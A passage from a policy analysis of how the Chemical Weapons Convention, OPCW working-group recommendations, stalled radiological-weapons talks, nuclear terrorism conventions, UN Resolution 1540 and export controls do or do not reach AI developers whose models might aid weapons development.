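Any State Party may propose an amendment. If at least a third of the members (65 states at present) support further discussion within 30 days, the States Parties hold an amendment conference. The proposal passes if a majority of all States Parties vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect for anyone. A single state can therefore block an amendment by voting no, or delay it for years by voting yes and being slow to ratify.

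States can change the annexes more easily if the change is administrative or technical. The Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a state objects. If one does, the Conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. All changes to the three schedules go through this procedure.

States first changed the convention's schedules after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, in which Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok agents that October. The Conference agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty months is quick for a treaty, but a generative model can propose new molecules within hours. States cannot update the schedules that fast, and they do not need to, because the general-purpose criterion already covers unlisted weapons. Until a chemical is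 listed, however, states go without the declarations and inspections that listing would require.

The schedules can list only chemicals, not software. A government that wanted AI companies or small automated laboratories to file declarations might instead try to change the detailed inspection rules in another annex, using the procedure for administrative or technical changes. Opponents would reply that a duty on a new industry is neither administrative nor technical. Their argument would be strong for AI companies but weaker for laboratories, which already make chemicals. The Conference would settle the dispute, so a single state could not veto the change as it could a full amendment.

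### From Rabat to a working group

The OPCW followed computing in chemistry well before chatbots. In 2012 its Scientific Advisory Board, made up of independent experts who advise the Director-General, drew attention to the growth of chemical databases. The board devoted a section of a 2018 report to AI and related fields, and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry for opportunities as well as risks.

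The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April, Arias invited ten outside experts to The Hague to explain what AI could do. *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) reports that IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part. Their participation gave the OPCW direct contact with at least one frontier developer. In July, Arias announced that he would set up a working group.

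That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat. The 190 participants came from governments, international bodies, universities, campaign groups and the chemical industry, and 46 States Parties took part, a little under a quarter of the membership. The conference's title referred to the role of AI in "advancing the implementation" of the treaty, which fairly reflects the emphasis. Participants discussed risks, but the OPCW's account (2025) gives at least as much space to sharing the benefits of AI among all regions and helping developing countries use it to meet their obligations.

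Britain was similarly interested in using AI. In its *Statement to the 108th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2025), it praised the Rabat meeting and the AI Research Challenge, an OPCW competition for research projects that Britain was helping to fund.

The Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence began work in January 2025. Arias asked it to find out how AI affected the treaty's purpose and what risks and opportunities AI created for implementing it. Of the six technical areas he named, two concerned the planning and production of chemicals, and the others were data management, predicting chemical properties, combining readings from several sensors, and training.

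The group's members came from 14 States Parties and included people from universities and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the Scientific Advisory Board chaired it. The European Union and the United States funded its work, and China hosted its June meeting in Shanghai, so governments that agree on little else about AI were evidently willing to support a technical study of it.

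### What the working group recommended

The group published its report in March 2026. Eight of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools, staff and inspection practice. For example, the group wants the Secretariat to use AI to read and organise declarations, with an expert reviewing the results. It also suggests virtual-reality training and a secure chatbot for inspectors, with no connection to outside networks. Other recommendations cover monitoring the field and helping countries with less AI experience.

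Three of the group's recommendations concern developers and suppliers more directly. One of them, recommendation four, is that the Secretariat keep a current list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools the public can use without an identity check. The Secretariat should also explain the treaty-related risks to these vendors and encourage them to govern their products actively.

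A list of this kind would help the Secretariat see which suppliers perform checks, and a national authority might learn that a supplier with weaker checks was based in its own country. But the recommendation describes specialised chemistry tools, so it may not cover general-purpose chatbots that can also answer synthesis questions. That would leave out the companies that have received most of the public attention. Persuasion is also less useful for open-source tools, because their makers cannot take them back from users.

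The fifth recommendation is for partnerships with AI and chemistry communities, scientific publishers and journals. The group hopes to get AI developers, chemists and arms control experts talking to one another, and to make developers more aware of the treaty. Including journals makes sense after the argument over how much of the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals study should have been published. But the partnerships, as described, would mainly pass information from the OPCW to developers, and the group does not propose that developers share test results or reports of misuse in return.

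The sixth recommendation is that the Secretariat draw up a list of indicators, perhaps through workshops with national experts, to help authorities recognise when someone is misusing AI. The group suggests indicators such as the acquisition or production of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, and sensitive queries through anonymous connections. It counts accidents and ignorance as misuse, as well as malice.

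A chemical supplier or a customs officer could see some of these signs, but not query patterns. The company that runs the platform has that information, and a national authority would see it only if the company reported it or a law gave officials access. Although the group designed the indicators for governments, they could also help companies decide what to look for. However, the recommendation does not include any duty to report.

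The group also asks the OPCW to engage systematically with leading developers of automated laboratories and to find ways to govern these laboratories that protect against misuse without blocking innovation. This may matter more than the vendor list, because the treaty's inspection rules come close to covering automated laboratories but not the other two technologies.

None of the 16 recommendations would place a binding duty on a developer, a laboratory or a state. The group could not impose one. It had assessed AI from a "purely scientific and technical perspective", according to a slide in the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and political questions were for the Director-General and the States Parties. This restraint probably made the report easier for governments to accept, but it also means that the OPCW's fullest study of AI does not recommend whether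 companies should be free to ignore the advice.

### How governments responded

The Executive Council discussed emerging technologies at its session of 10 to 13 March 2026. The Secretariat gave a briefing and 18 delegations spoke. The Council's official report records no decision on that agenda item.

Germany's response was among the warmest. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, called the recommendations well balanced and looked forward to concrete steps by the Secretariat. He also welcomed the creation of a post for an AI adviser, so at least some of the organisation's preparations began before the report had gone through its formal stages. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the report, asked that outside experts and civil society be involved in the follow-up work, and offered further voluntary funding.

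India (2026) was more guarded. It took note of the recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that stops short of approval, and wanted States Parties to examine them together. Much of its concern was about the OPCW's own use of AI, including its cost, data security, human oversight and effect on the Secretariat's priorities. India also stressed the treaty's promise of cooperation in peaceful chemistry. It recommended the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of AI resources that several states had endorsed at a summit in India the month before.

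The Czech Republic (2026) wanted emerging technologies to stay at the top of the agenda and welcomed a workshop on AI planned for April in South Korea. South Korea had told the Conference the previous November that AI was both a tool for peaceful chemistry and a source of risk (Republic of Korea, *Agenda Item 21*, 2025).

Ukraine (2026) praised the working group but treated drones as the emerging technology that mattered. It said Russian forces were using them to drop toxic chemicals and riot control agents into trenches, in small amounts that drove soldiers out and left little evidence. The accusation helps explain why AI competes with other issues for the Council's time, since a possible future risk from chatbots can look remote to a government that reports chemical attacks on its soldiers now.

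India, Germany, the European Union, the Czech Republic and Ukraine all supported some part of the OPCW's work on AI, but none asked for rules that would bind AI developers.

### After March

Arias told the Council that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. He had made it available early so that states could use it as a basis for discussion. The Board's next session was due to run from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

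It is unclear whether the Board adopted the report in May or whether a Director-General has since endorsed it. In 2025, Arias responded to the Board's April report on 10 June, in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). On a similar timetable in 2026, he would have responded near the end of his term. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, succeeded him in July, so she may have been the one to decide whether to endorse the report.

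Formal endorsement of the recommendations would make little practical difference to AI companies. The Secretariat could start a vendor list or hold a workshop without it, if it had the staff and money. Endorsement would give the recommendations more weight inside the organisation, but it could not make them binding.

Governments kept raising the subject through the autumn. In October, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called on states to strengthen and update the inspection system in light of new technology. The same month, the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* reported on a conference where Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting US defence official, warned that AI and automated chemistry were lowering barriers and stressed the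 need to work with industry.

The annual Conference of the States Parties, the first under Dallafior, met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November. On the opening day, TASS listed the main business as the 2027 programme and budget, elections to the Executive Council, a review of how states had carried out the treaty in 2025, and cooperation in peaceful chemistry. AI was not on that list, but states may still have discussed it or made a decision about it later in the week, since the list came from a news agency's preview rather than the official agenda or final report.

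Britain told the Conference that the rapid development of AI may "alter proliferation risks", meaning the chance that chemical weapons will spread to more states or groups, and that the OPCW should anticipate these changes rather than simply react to them. But Britain presented Russia as the gravest threat to the treaty, and its statement, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, includes only a few sentences on AI among passages on Ukraine, Sudan and Syria.

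Britain proposed using the time before the Sixth Review Conference, in 2028, to get the Secretariat's expertise and tools ready for technological change. States hold these conferences about every five years to examine how the treaty is working and set priorities for the next period. Britain sees the 2028 conference as a chance for substantial reform of the inspection system, but it did not say whether reform should extend to software, small automated laboratories or the companies that run them.

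A Review Conference can give the Secretariat new tasks and urge governments to tighten their laws, but it cannot amend the treaty by itself. It may also fail to agree on anything. The Review Conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without a final document that every state accepted.

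## Radiological weapons, which no treaty bans outright

No treaty bans radiological weapons the way the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the outline of such a treaty in 1979, and a wider group of states argued over it until 1992 without reaching agreement. The gap therefore predates today's AI models by decades, and software did not cause it. States have agreed on more measures against terrorism. Two conventions require them to punish certain acts involving radioactive or nuclear material, and a voluntary code covers the security of radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry.

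### From the 1948 definition to a joint draft

The UN counted radiological weapons among weapons of mass destruction from the start. *New types and systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) recounts that in 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in order to exclude them from its remit. Its list named atomic explosive weapons, "radioactive material weapons", and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapon with effects as destructive as these, according to *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990).

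States later banned biological and chemical weapons in separate treaties and limited the spread of nuclear weapons in a third. Of the kinds of weapons named in 1948, only radioactive material weapons have no treaty of their own.

In 1969, at Malta's initiative, the UN General Assembly asked disarmament negotiators in Geneva to consider controls on radiological warfare conducted without a nuclear explosion. The Netherlands concluded in 1970 that such warfare was possible in theory but had little practical importance. The United Nations (1985) still noted in its disarmament yearbook that no such weapons were known to exist. Iraq later admitted to UN inspectors that it had tested radiological bombs in 1987, though it did not deploy them.

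A ban also looked easy because no army had radiological weapons to give up. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was promoting a broader treaty against all new weapons of mass destruction, including those not yet invented. Western governments objected that they could neither define nor verify such a ban, and preferred to deal with particular weapons as they appeared. Radiological weapons were specific enough for both sides, and the United States proposed a ban on them in 1976. Two years later, the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament agreed by consensus that states should conclude a convention banning them.

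In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev confirmed that their governments had agreed on the main elements of a treaty banning radiological weapons. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Israelyan, presented the joint proposal soon afterwards to the Committee on Disarmament, the forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament, according to the committee's records. The treaty would have prohibited the development, production, stockpiling and use of these weapons, much as the CWC later did for chemical ones.

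The two governments defined the weapon by how it harms people. A draft resolution before the UN General Assembly that year similarly referred to injury "by means of the radiation" that decaying material gives off. The joint proposal excluded nuclear explosives, which also spread radioactive material. Without that exclusion, a ban on radiological weapons could have become a ban on nuclear weapons, which neither superpower would have accepted.

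### Why the talks stalled

On 17 March 1980 the Committee on Disarmament set up a group to negotiate the treaty. Both superpowers sponsored the text, but other members had objections that the two had not settled between themselves.

Some non-aligned states disliked the exclusion of nuclear explosives, because a treaty that left them out might seem to accept nuclear weapons. They also saw little reason to spend time on radiological weapons, which nobody had, while the nuclear powers kept thousands of nuclear weapons.

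Sweden argued that the most realistic way to wage radiological war was to bomb a nuclear power station, and it wanted the treaty to forbid such attacks. Other governments replied that these attacks belonged to the laws of war, which already dealt with them in part. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made the question more pressing and more divisive. The negotiators eventually discussed radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities separately, but could not agree on whether one treaty should cover both.

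The Committee and its successor take decisions by consensus, so any of these disputes was enough to prevent a treaty. The General Assembly passed a resolution on radiological weapons every year from 1979 to 1992, and a negotiating committee was still working on the subject in 1992. The Conference on Disarmament then deadlocked on almost every issue. It finished its last treaty negotiations, on nuclear testing, in 1996.

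### The Assembly returns to the subject

The United States brought the issue of radiological weapons back to the UN General Assembly in 2023. The resulting resolution, *Radiological weapons* (2023), calls on all states not to use such weapons or to design, make or store anything meant to serve as one. It also urges the Conference on Disarmament to begin negotiating a binding ban in 2024. Resolutions of this kind express a political view and create no legal duty.

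The proposed treaty would be narrower than the 1979 draft, banning only the use of radiological weapons by states. The Assembly describes this as "an initial step". Latvia, speaking for a group of co-sponsors, defended the narrower scope by arguing that a broader negotiation would be more complex. Canada similarly argued for building a norm against use first.

The difference matters for AI because a model might contribute to the planning and design of a weapon. A ban on development covers a government that uses a model this way, whereas a ban on use alone would apply only once someone releases radioactive material, after that work is complete.

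In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 159 states voted for the American draft, 5 voted against it (Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria) and 13 abstained. The United Nations' meeting record, *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*, shows that states disagreed more about the scope of a ban and where to negotiate it than about whether radiological weapons were acceptable.

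Iran proposed amendments to make the negotiations cover development, production and stockpiling as well as use, and pointed out that the Assembly had supported a full ban for decades. It had a good point on substance, since the United States had proposed the same thing in 1979. But the American delegate warned that his country would withdraw its sponsorship if the amendments passed, and several other sponsors said the same. They also complained that Iran had repeated proposals they had already turned down in consultations. The Committee rejected the amendments by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions.

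Cuba abstained, complaining that the text did not directly appeal to states not to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The second paragraph of the adopted resolution does contain such an appeal. Cuba's complaint applies better to the proposed treaty, which would not cover those activities.

Egypt, which also abstained, had broader doubts. It argued that states had no agreed definition of a radiological weapon, that none was known to have been used in a military confrontation, and that the humanitarian consequences could not match those of weapons of mass destruction. It also found it hard to prioritise this ban while nuclear-armed states refused to ban the use of nuclear weapons. The first objection has some force for AI developers too, because companies that want to test for radiological misuse have no treaty definition to use and so write their own. For example, Gupta and colleagues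 tested plans for devices or materials that harm people through ionising radiation or contamination, and added a threshold of 100 casualties that is not based on any treaty.

Saudi Arabia abstained but supported negotiations, provided that a treaty protected peaceful uses and that states outside the Conference on Disarmament could take part. Brazil voted in favour and wanted the physical security of radioactive material to remain with the IAEA. Mexico also voted in favour, but saw no solution in sending the subject to a body that had failed to do its job for 25 years.

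Mexico's objection may be the most important in practice. The Conference has 65 members, including all five states that voted against the resolution, and any member can block the start of negotiations. Russia accused the United States of using the Assembly's authority to impose a disputed initiative on the Conference. The large majority in the Assembly therefore did little to improve the chances of a treaty, and the Conference did not begin negotiations in 2024.

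The subject soon faded from the Assembly's agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament campaign group, lists 63 drafts, none on radiological weapons. Two dealt with AI. The one on its military use passed in committee by 163 votes to 5, and the one on its place in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Neither title covers civilian AI systems that might help someone make a radiological weapon.

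Belarus still promotes the older Soviet approach of banning new weapons of mass destruction in general. The First Committee adopted its latest resolution in November 2026, with 177 states in favour, according to *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. China, Russia and Pakistan were among the 20 sponsors. Support for that resolution does not help much with radiological weapons, because the UN has listed them as weapons of mass destruction since 1948. They have already been identified and need a treaty.

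### Rules aimed at terrorists

States have found it easier to agree on rules for private attackers than for their own armed forces. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Preventing the acquisition by terrorists of radioactive sources* (2024) by 186 votes to none, with one abstention. The resolution supports a group of existing instruments, three of which are most relevant here.

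| Instrument | Binding? | What it covers | Does it reach information or advice? | Duty on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Yes, on states that join | Private possession or use of radioactive material to cause serious harm | Yes, when someone provides it knowingly | Only through national law, mainly not to help knowingly |
| Physical protection convention (1979) and its 2005 amendment | Yes, on states that join | Nuclear material and, under the amendment, nuclear facilities | Yes, for some help with crimes and for sensitive security details | Only through national law |
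| IAEA code of conduct on radioactive sources | No | Government control of dangerous sources | Mainly confidential information about sources | None |

### The nuclear terrorism convention

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism covers much more than nuclear bombs. Its definition of radioactive material includes any radioactive substance whose radiation could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The convention can therefore apply to a stolen medical source, or to a device that spreads radioactive material or exposes people to radiation without an explosion.

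Article 2 makes it a crime to possess such material, or to make or possess such a device, with intent to cause death, serious bodily injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. Using the material is a crime if done with any of those intentions or to force a government, organisation or person to do something. The same applies to damaging a nuclear facility in a way that releases or risks releasing radioactive material. Attempts and credible threats are also crimes.

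Under the convention, the intent to cause harm distinguishes a criminal from a hospital, which may own the same radioactive source. The general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons also depends on intent, and an AI developer would find the convention's test just as hard to apply to users' questions.

The convention covers information more explicitly than the CWC does. Article 2 applies to accomplices and to anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, either to further the group's criminal purpose or knowing what it intends to do. Article 7 requires states to take practicable measures against preparations on their territory, including measures to prohibit illegal activities by people and organisations that "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for the crimes.

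This wording could cover an AI company. If its staff learned that a customer planned to use a stolen radioactive source against people and kept serving them, the model's answers would be hard to distinguish from technical information given by a human adviser. The word "knowingly" makes the convention clearer than the CWC, which bans assisting "in any way" without specifying the helper's state of mind. This requirement of knowledge also excludes most of what a chatbot does, because a developer whose model answers an ordinary question about radiation usually knows nothing about the user's plans. Whether a company "knows" what an automated filter has flagged is as uncertain here as it is for chemical weapons.

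Article 7 might also support more active regulation. A government could decide that requiring AI companies to report users who appear to be planning attacks is one practicable way to prevent them, and cite the convention as a reason for the law. But the convention does not mention testing, user checks or reporting by technology companies, so a government that required none of these could still argue strongly that it had complied.

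The convention also does not cover what states' armed forces do in armed conflict, or their official duties at other times where other international law applies. It is therefore no substitute for the treaty that the superpowers drafted in 1979. The Assembly's 2024 resolution encourages states that have not joined the convention to do so. The United States, China, Britain and France are all parties, so many leading AI developers are based in countries that must criminalise these acts.

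### Nuclear material and ordinary sources

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1979, the same year as the abandoned draft on radiological weapons. The convention was originally meant mainly to protect nuclear material during international transport and to make states punish people who stole or misused it.

An amendment adopted in July 2005 extended the protection to nuclear facilities and to material that stays within one country, and made sabotage of those facilities a crime. This partly addresses the concern Sweden had raised about power stations, but only for private saboteurs, since the amendment does not govern armed forces in wartime. It took effect in May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption, which shows how long even an agreed change to a treaty can take.

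Most medical and industrial sources fall outside the physical protection convention because it defines nuclear material as plutonium and certain forms of uranium, which are connected to nuclear fuel or weapons. This definition excludes the radioactive cobalt in cancer-treatment machines and the caesium in many industrial gauges. Stealing these sources may be a serious crime under national law or the nuclear terrorism convention, but the physical protection convention does not require states to guard them.

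The amended convention covers advice much as the nuclear terrorism convention does, by treating certain intentional contributions to a group's crime as offences. It also includes the principle that states should protect the confidentiality of details whose disclosure could weaken security at a nuclear site, such as its guarding arrangements.

A national secrecy law based on that principle could apply to an AI developer if, for example, its staff obtained leaked security plans and used them as training data. It would not apply to a general explanation of radioactivity, or to most answers about a hospital's radioactive source. The principle is addressed to states, and each decides how to carry it out.

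### The code of conduct

The IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources covers ordinary sources. The agency's board approved the current version in 2003. Under the code, a state should have a regulator with power over dangerous sources, license the people who use them, and keep a national register of the most dangerous ones. It should also arrange to find lost sources and to secure those their owners no longer need.

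The code is not legally binding, but it has broad support. The UN General Assembly counted 149 IAEA members that had made a political commitment to it by late 2024. By then, 131 states had made a similar commitment to the supplementary guidance on imports and exports, but only 58 to the guidance on disused sources. The low support for the latter is a weakness, because owners have less reason to pay for guarding a source they no longer need.

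The code has no rules on what an AI developer's model may explain. Its provisions on information mostly concern confidentiality, such as protecting the data in a government's register. A company that handled this data would have reason to keep it confidential, but the code could not compel it to.

The code still affects how much harm an AI model could cause. A regulator that checks a buyer's identity and purpose can stop a sale whether the buyer learned about the source from a chatbot, a textbook or an accomplice. An attacker needs a source whatever advice is available, so better control of sources could protect against models that no government supervises, including open-weight ones. But the protection depends on the weakest national system, and the Assembly noted with concern that some nuclear and radioactive material was outside regulatory control or being trafficked.

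An IAEA conference in 2022 called for more study of whether a convention on radioactive sources would be worthwhile. The Assembly took note of this in 2024 but only invited states to consider whether to evaluate the existing rules. Such a convention could make the code's recommendations binding, but it would not necessarily ban radiological weapons or regulate advice about them.

### The gap beside the chemical treaty

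No equivalent of the CWC bans radiological weapons, so a government could ask an AI model to help develop one without breaking such a treaty. The laws of war still forbid indiscriminate attacks and would make many uses of the weapon illegal, but they do not generally prohibit a state from developing or storing one.

States do not have to declare their radioactive sources to an international body that checks for radiological weapons. The main task of IAEA inspectors under the agency's safeguards agreements is to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to nuclear weapons. They do not inspect hospitals to see whether anyone is using the radioactive source from a treatment machine to make a dirty bomb. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of lost, stolen and smuggled material, but states choose whether to take part.

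The lack of a ban that binds states does not necessarily make it easier for a private person to get help from a chatbot. For that risk, the nuclear terrorism convention partly fills the role that the CWC's criminal provisions play for chemical weapons, and it is clearer about the supply of information. The greater loss is that no organization is dedicated to radiological weapons. The OPCW's members could ask it to study AI because it was already responsible for the chemical weapons treaty. The obvious candidate for radiological weapons is the IAEA, but its responsibilities are much wider and its guidance on securing radioactive sources is voluntary.

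### The IAEA and AI

The IAEA deals with AI both as a tool for the agency and the nuclear industry and as something an attacker might misuse. Its most visible work has been on AI as a tool. It has explored using machine learning to help safeguards inspectors review large amounts of surveillance footage and other data. In December 2025 it held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy, largely about nuclear electricity for data centres and the use of AI in the nuclear industry.

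These activities can improve security indirectly. For instance, software that detects unusual movement in a storage area might help staff discover a theft sooner. But an agency can use AI well without deciding what information about radioactive sources a commercial model should provide to a stranger.

It is less clear what the IAEA did about that second problem in 2025 and 2026. The Assembly's 2024 resolution describes the agency's role in source security at some length, including technical guidance and help with national laws, but does not mention AI. Guidance for AI developers would fit that role reasonably well. IAEA specialists could explain which information is sensitive and which is routine in medicine and industry, which a company's own chemists may not be able to tell.

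Such guidance would be advisory for companies, since the IAEA has no authority to make a developer test a model or hand over the results. A company that discovered a user asking how to exploit a stolen radioactive source would probably contact its own country's police or regulator, much as Anthropic worked with a US agency on its nuclear classifier. The government could then report the theft to the IAEA's database, if it had chosen to join the database.

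## Security Council duties and export controls

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the UN Security Council can bind every UN member. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to make binding decisions on threats to peace. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing from September 2004, notes that the resolution binds all members but does not authorise the use of force. The resolution therefore covers the few states that never joined the CWC, such as Egypt and North Korea. Among other things, it requires every state to control exports. When governments require companies to get permission before sending know-how abroad, they most often do so through export law.

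### What states must do

The first three operative paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) contain the main duties. Under paragraph 1, states must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government agency that gave an armed group access to an AI model for this purpose would break this rule.

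Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transfer or use these weapons, or to assist or finance anyone who does. Non-state actors include any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term can cover companies as well as terrorist groups. Like the CWC, the text does not specify what someone who assists must know.

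Paragraph 3 requires states to take preventive measures. They must set up controls over "related materials", including accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. They must also control services connected with exports, such as financing and transport, and check who will ultimately use the goods. These measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution leaves each government to decide what that means.

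Later paragraphs mostly use weaker verbs. For example, the Council "calls upon" states to find ways to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. A government that had never spoken to its AI companies about weapons law would be ignoring this request but not breaking a binding duty.

### Software and advice

Whether paragraph 3 applies to AI depends largely on the definition of "related materials". The term covers materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that appear in relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists.

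The definition of "related materials" includes "technology" but does not explain the word, and it mentions neither software nor advice. In export law, technology usually means technical information, so written instructions for making a listed chemical could qualify. A language model is a harder case because being useful to a weapons designer is not enough. An international arrangement or a national list must also cover it. A government that added certain AI models to its own list because they could help design chemical weapons could reasonably treat them as related materials without any change to the resolution. Other governments would probably not have to follow, since paragraph 6 treats control lists as a national matter.

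Paragraph 3's reference to services covers only those related to the export of listed items, such as shipping them. A chatbot's answer is not usually connected to an export, so the reference does not fill the gap.

### Radiological weapons

The operative paragraphs name nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not radiological ones. Radioactive sources appear only in the preamble, where the Council acknowledges that many states have taken measures to secure sensitive materials, including measures the IAEA's code of conduct recommends.

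The resolution's duties apply only to the three kinds of weapon it names, and radiological weapons are not among them. UN usage counts them as "weapons of mass destruction", but Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the text does not use that phrase in any operational sense. Some nuclear material that could go into a dirty bomb is still subject to controls because it could also go into a nuclear weapon. A caesium source from an industrial gauge cannot be used in a nuclear weapon, so the resolution does not clearly require states to control its export or to punish someone who explains how to misuse it. The nuclear terrorism convention covers both the weapon and the advice better, but only for states that have joined it.

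### A committee that reports

The resolution also set up a committee of all 15 Council members, usually called the 1540 Committee, to report to the Council on how states are carrying out their duties. The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution does not let it fine states or overrule national laws. The Council kept the power to take further decisions, and each of its permanent members has a veto.

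The Committee collects national reports, records each state's laws in a standard table called a matrix, and helps governments that ask. Its chair told the Council that 185 states had submitted a first report by August 2025 and eight had not, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) reports that the Committee's current mandate lasts until November 2032. British and American delegates complained at the time that one unnamed member had blocked a stronger mandate.

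The Committee has struggled with simpler matters than AI. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. The United States wants looser supervision of the experts, while Russia wants the Committee to direct them strictly. American diplomats accuse Russia of keeping the experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including chemical weapons investigations.

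In 2025 the Committee went through six drafts of its yearly programme of work without adopting any. The 2026 programme needed only one draft. In *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the British diplomat Laura Navalta explains that areas that could have led to disagreement were deliberately left out of the text. That was sensible diplomacy, but a committee that agrees on its programme by leaving out disputes is unlikely to settle what the resolution requires of AI companies.

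### What the Committee has heard about AI

At the Council's August 2025 debate, Algeria's delegate warned that AI and other fast-moving technology had intensified the threat from non-state actors. The UAE Mission to the UN had raised a similar concern in an earlier statement. South Korea asked the Committee to consider whether its matrix, last revised in 2017, still suits current technology. Governments use the matrix to find gaps in their laws, so if it has no entry for remote access to scientific software, a state could appear to have complete controls without having considered such access.

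Russia's comments at the same debate suggest that it would object to a proposal on AI. Its delegate rejected any oversight role for the Committee and objected to "artificially introducing" topics including digital development and information security. China was concerned that export controls might deprive developing countries of peaceful technology.

Most of the work on AI has taken place around the Committee, and it does not change what states have to do. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025) describes a project that British universities started in September 2025, with the UN disarmament office as partner, to study emerging technology and the resolution. At the project's symposium in June 2026, participants discussed AI, technology sold as a service and the transfer of know-how without goods. The disarmament office has also sought funding for an AI tool to help officials identify controlled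 items.

The 1540 Committee has adopted its first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary. The next comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 is due by December 2027, and preparations have begun. The three earlier reviews were in 2009, 2016 and 2022 (1540 Committee, 2025).

### The supplier groups

The "arrangements" in the resolution's definition are mainly export control groups, which are informal associations of supplier countries. Members agree on lists of sensitive items and license exports of them under their own laws, but membership creates no treaty obligation.

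The Australia Group is the most important export control arrangement for chemical weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons whose ingredients came partly from Western companies. Its lists cover precursors, certain production equipment, and the technology directly associated with them, including documents and technical assistance such as training and consulting. The Group has more than 40 members. Russia and China are not among them, although China has its own export controls on many of the same chemicals.

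The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls nuclear material, reactors and equipment that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. It does little about dirty bombs because its lists include a few radioactive substances but not the ordinary cobalt and caesium sources that hospitals and industry use. Exporting states mostly rely on the IAEA's voluntary guidance for those sources.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and a long list of goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced electronics. Its munitions list also includes chemical warfare agents, radioactive material selected or modified to cause more casualties, and the technology required to develop or produce them. Wassenaar therefore controls some know-how about radiological weapons that Resolution 1540 does not mention. But it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so adding AI models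 to the list would need Russia's agreement.

Pakistan told the Council in 2025 that export control groups must avoid "cartelization", meaning they should not become clubs that protect their members' trade. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution obliges every state to control exports while a minority of states write the best-known control lists.

### How a list becomes law

A supplier group's list legally binds a company only if the company's country has put the list into national law. The European Union does this in its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which combines the groups' lists in one annex. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates civilian items with possible military uses, while the State Department controls military items, including chemical agents and technical data about them. Coverage is uneven elsewhere. Only six of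 the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control legislation in 2026, by UNODA's count, more than twenty years after the Security Council made such controls compulsory.

Lists cannot anticipate every item, so many countries add a catch-all rule. The American rule requires a licence for any item within the regulations, even an unlisted one, if the exporter knows it will help someone develop or make chemical weapons. A separate rule restricts the support, including services, that US citizens and companies may give to a chemical weapons effort. In the EU, an exporter that knows an item will be used for chemical weapons must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Like Resolution 1540, both sets of catch-all rules name chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not radiological ones.

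Export controls are well suited to physical goods. The delivery company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens every shipment, customer and vendor, including against sanctions lists. An AI company can screen its customers in a similar way, but it has no physical shipment to inspect.

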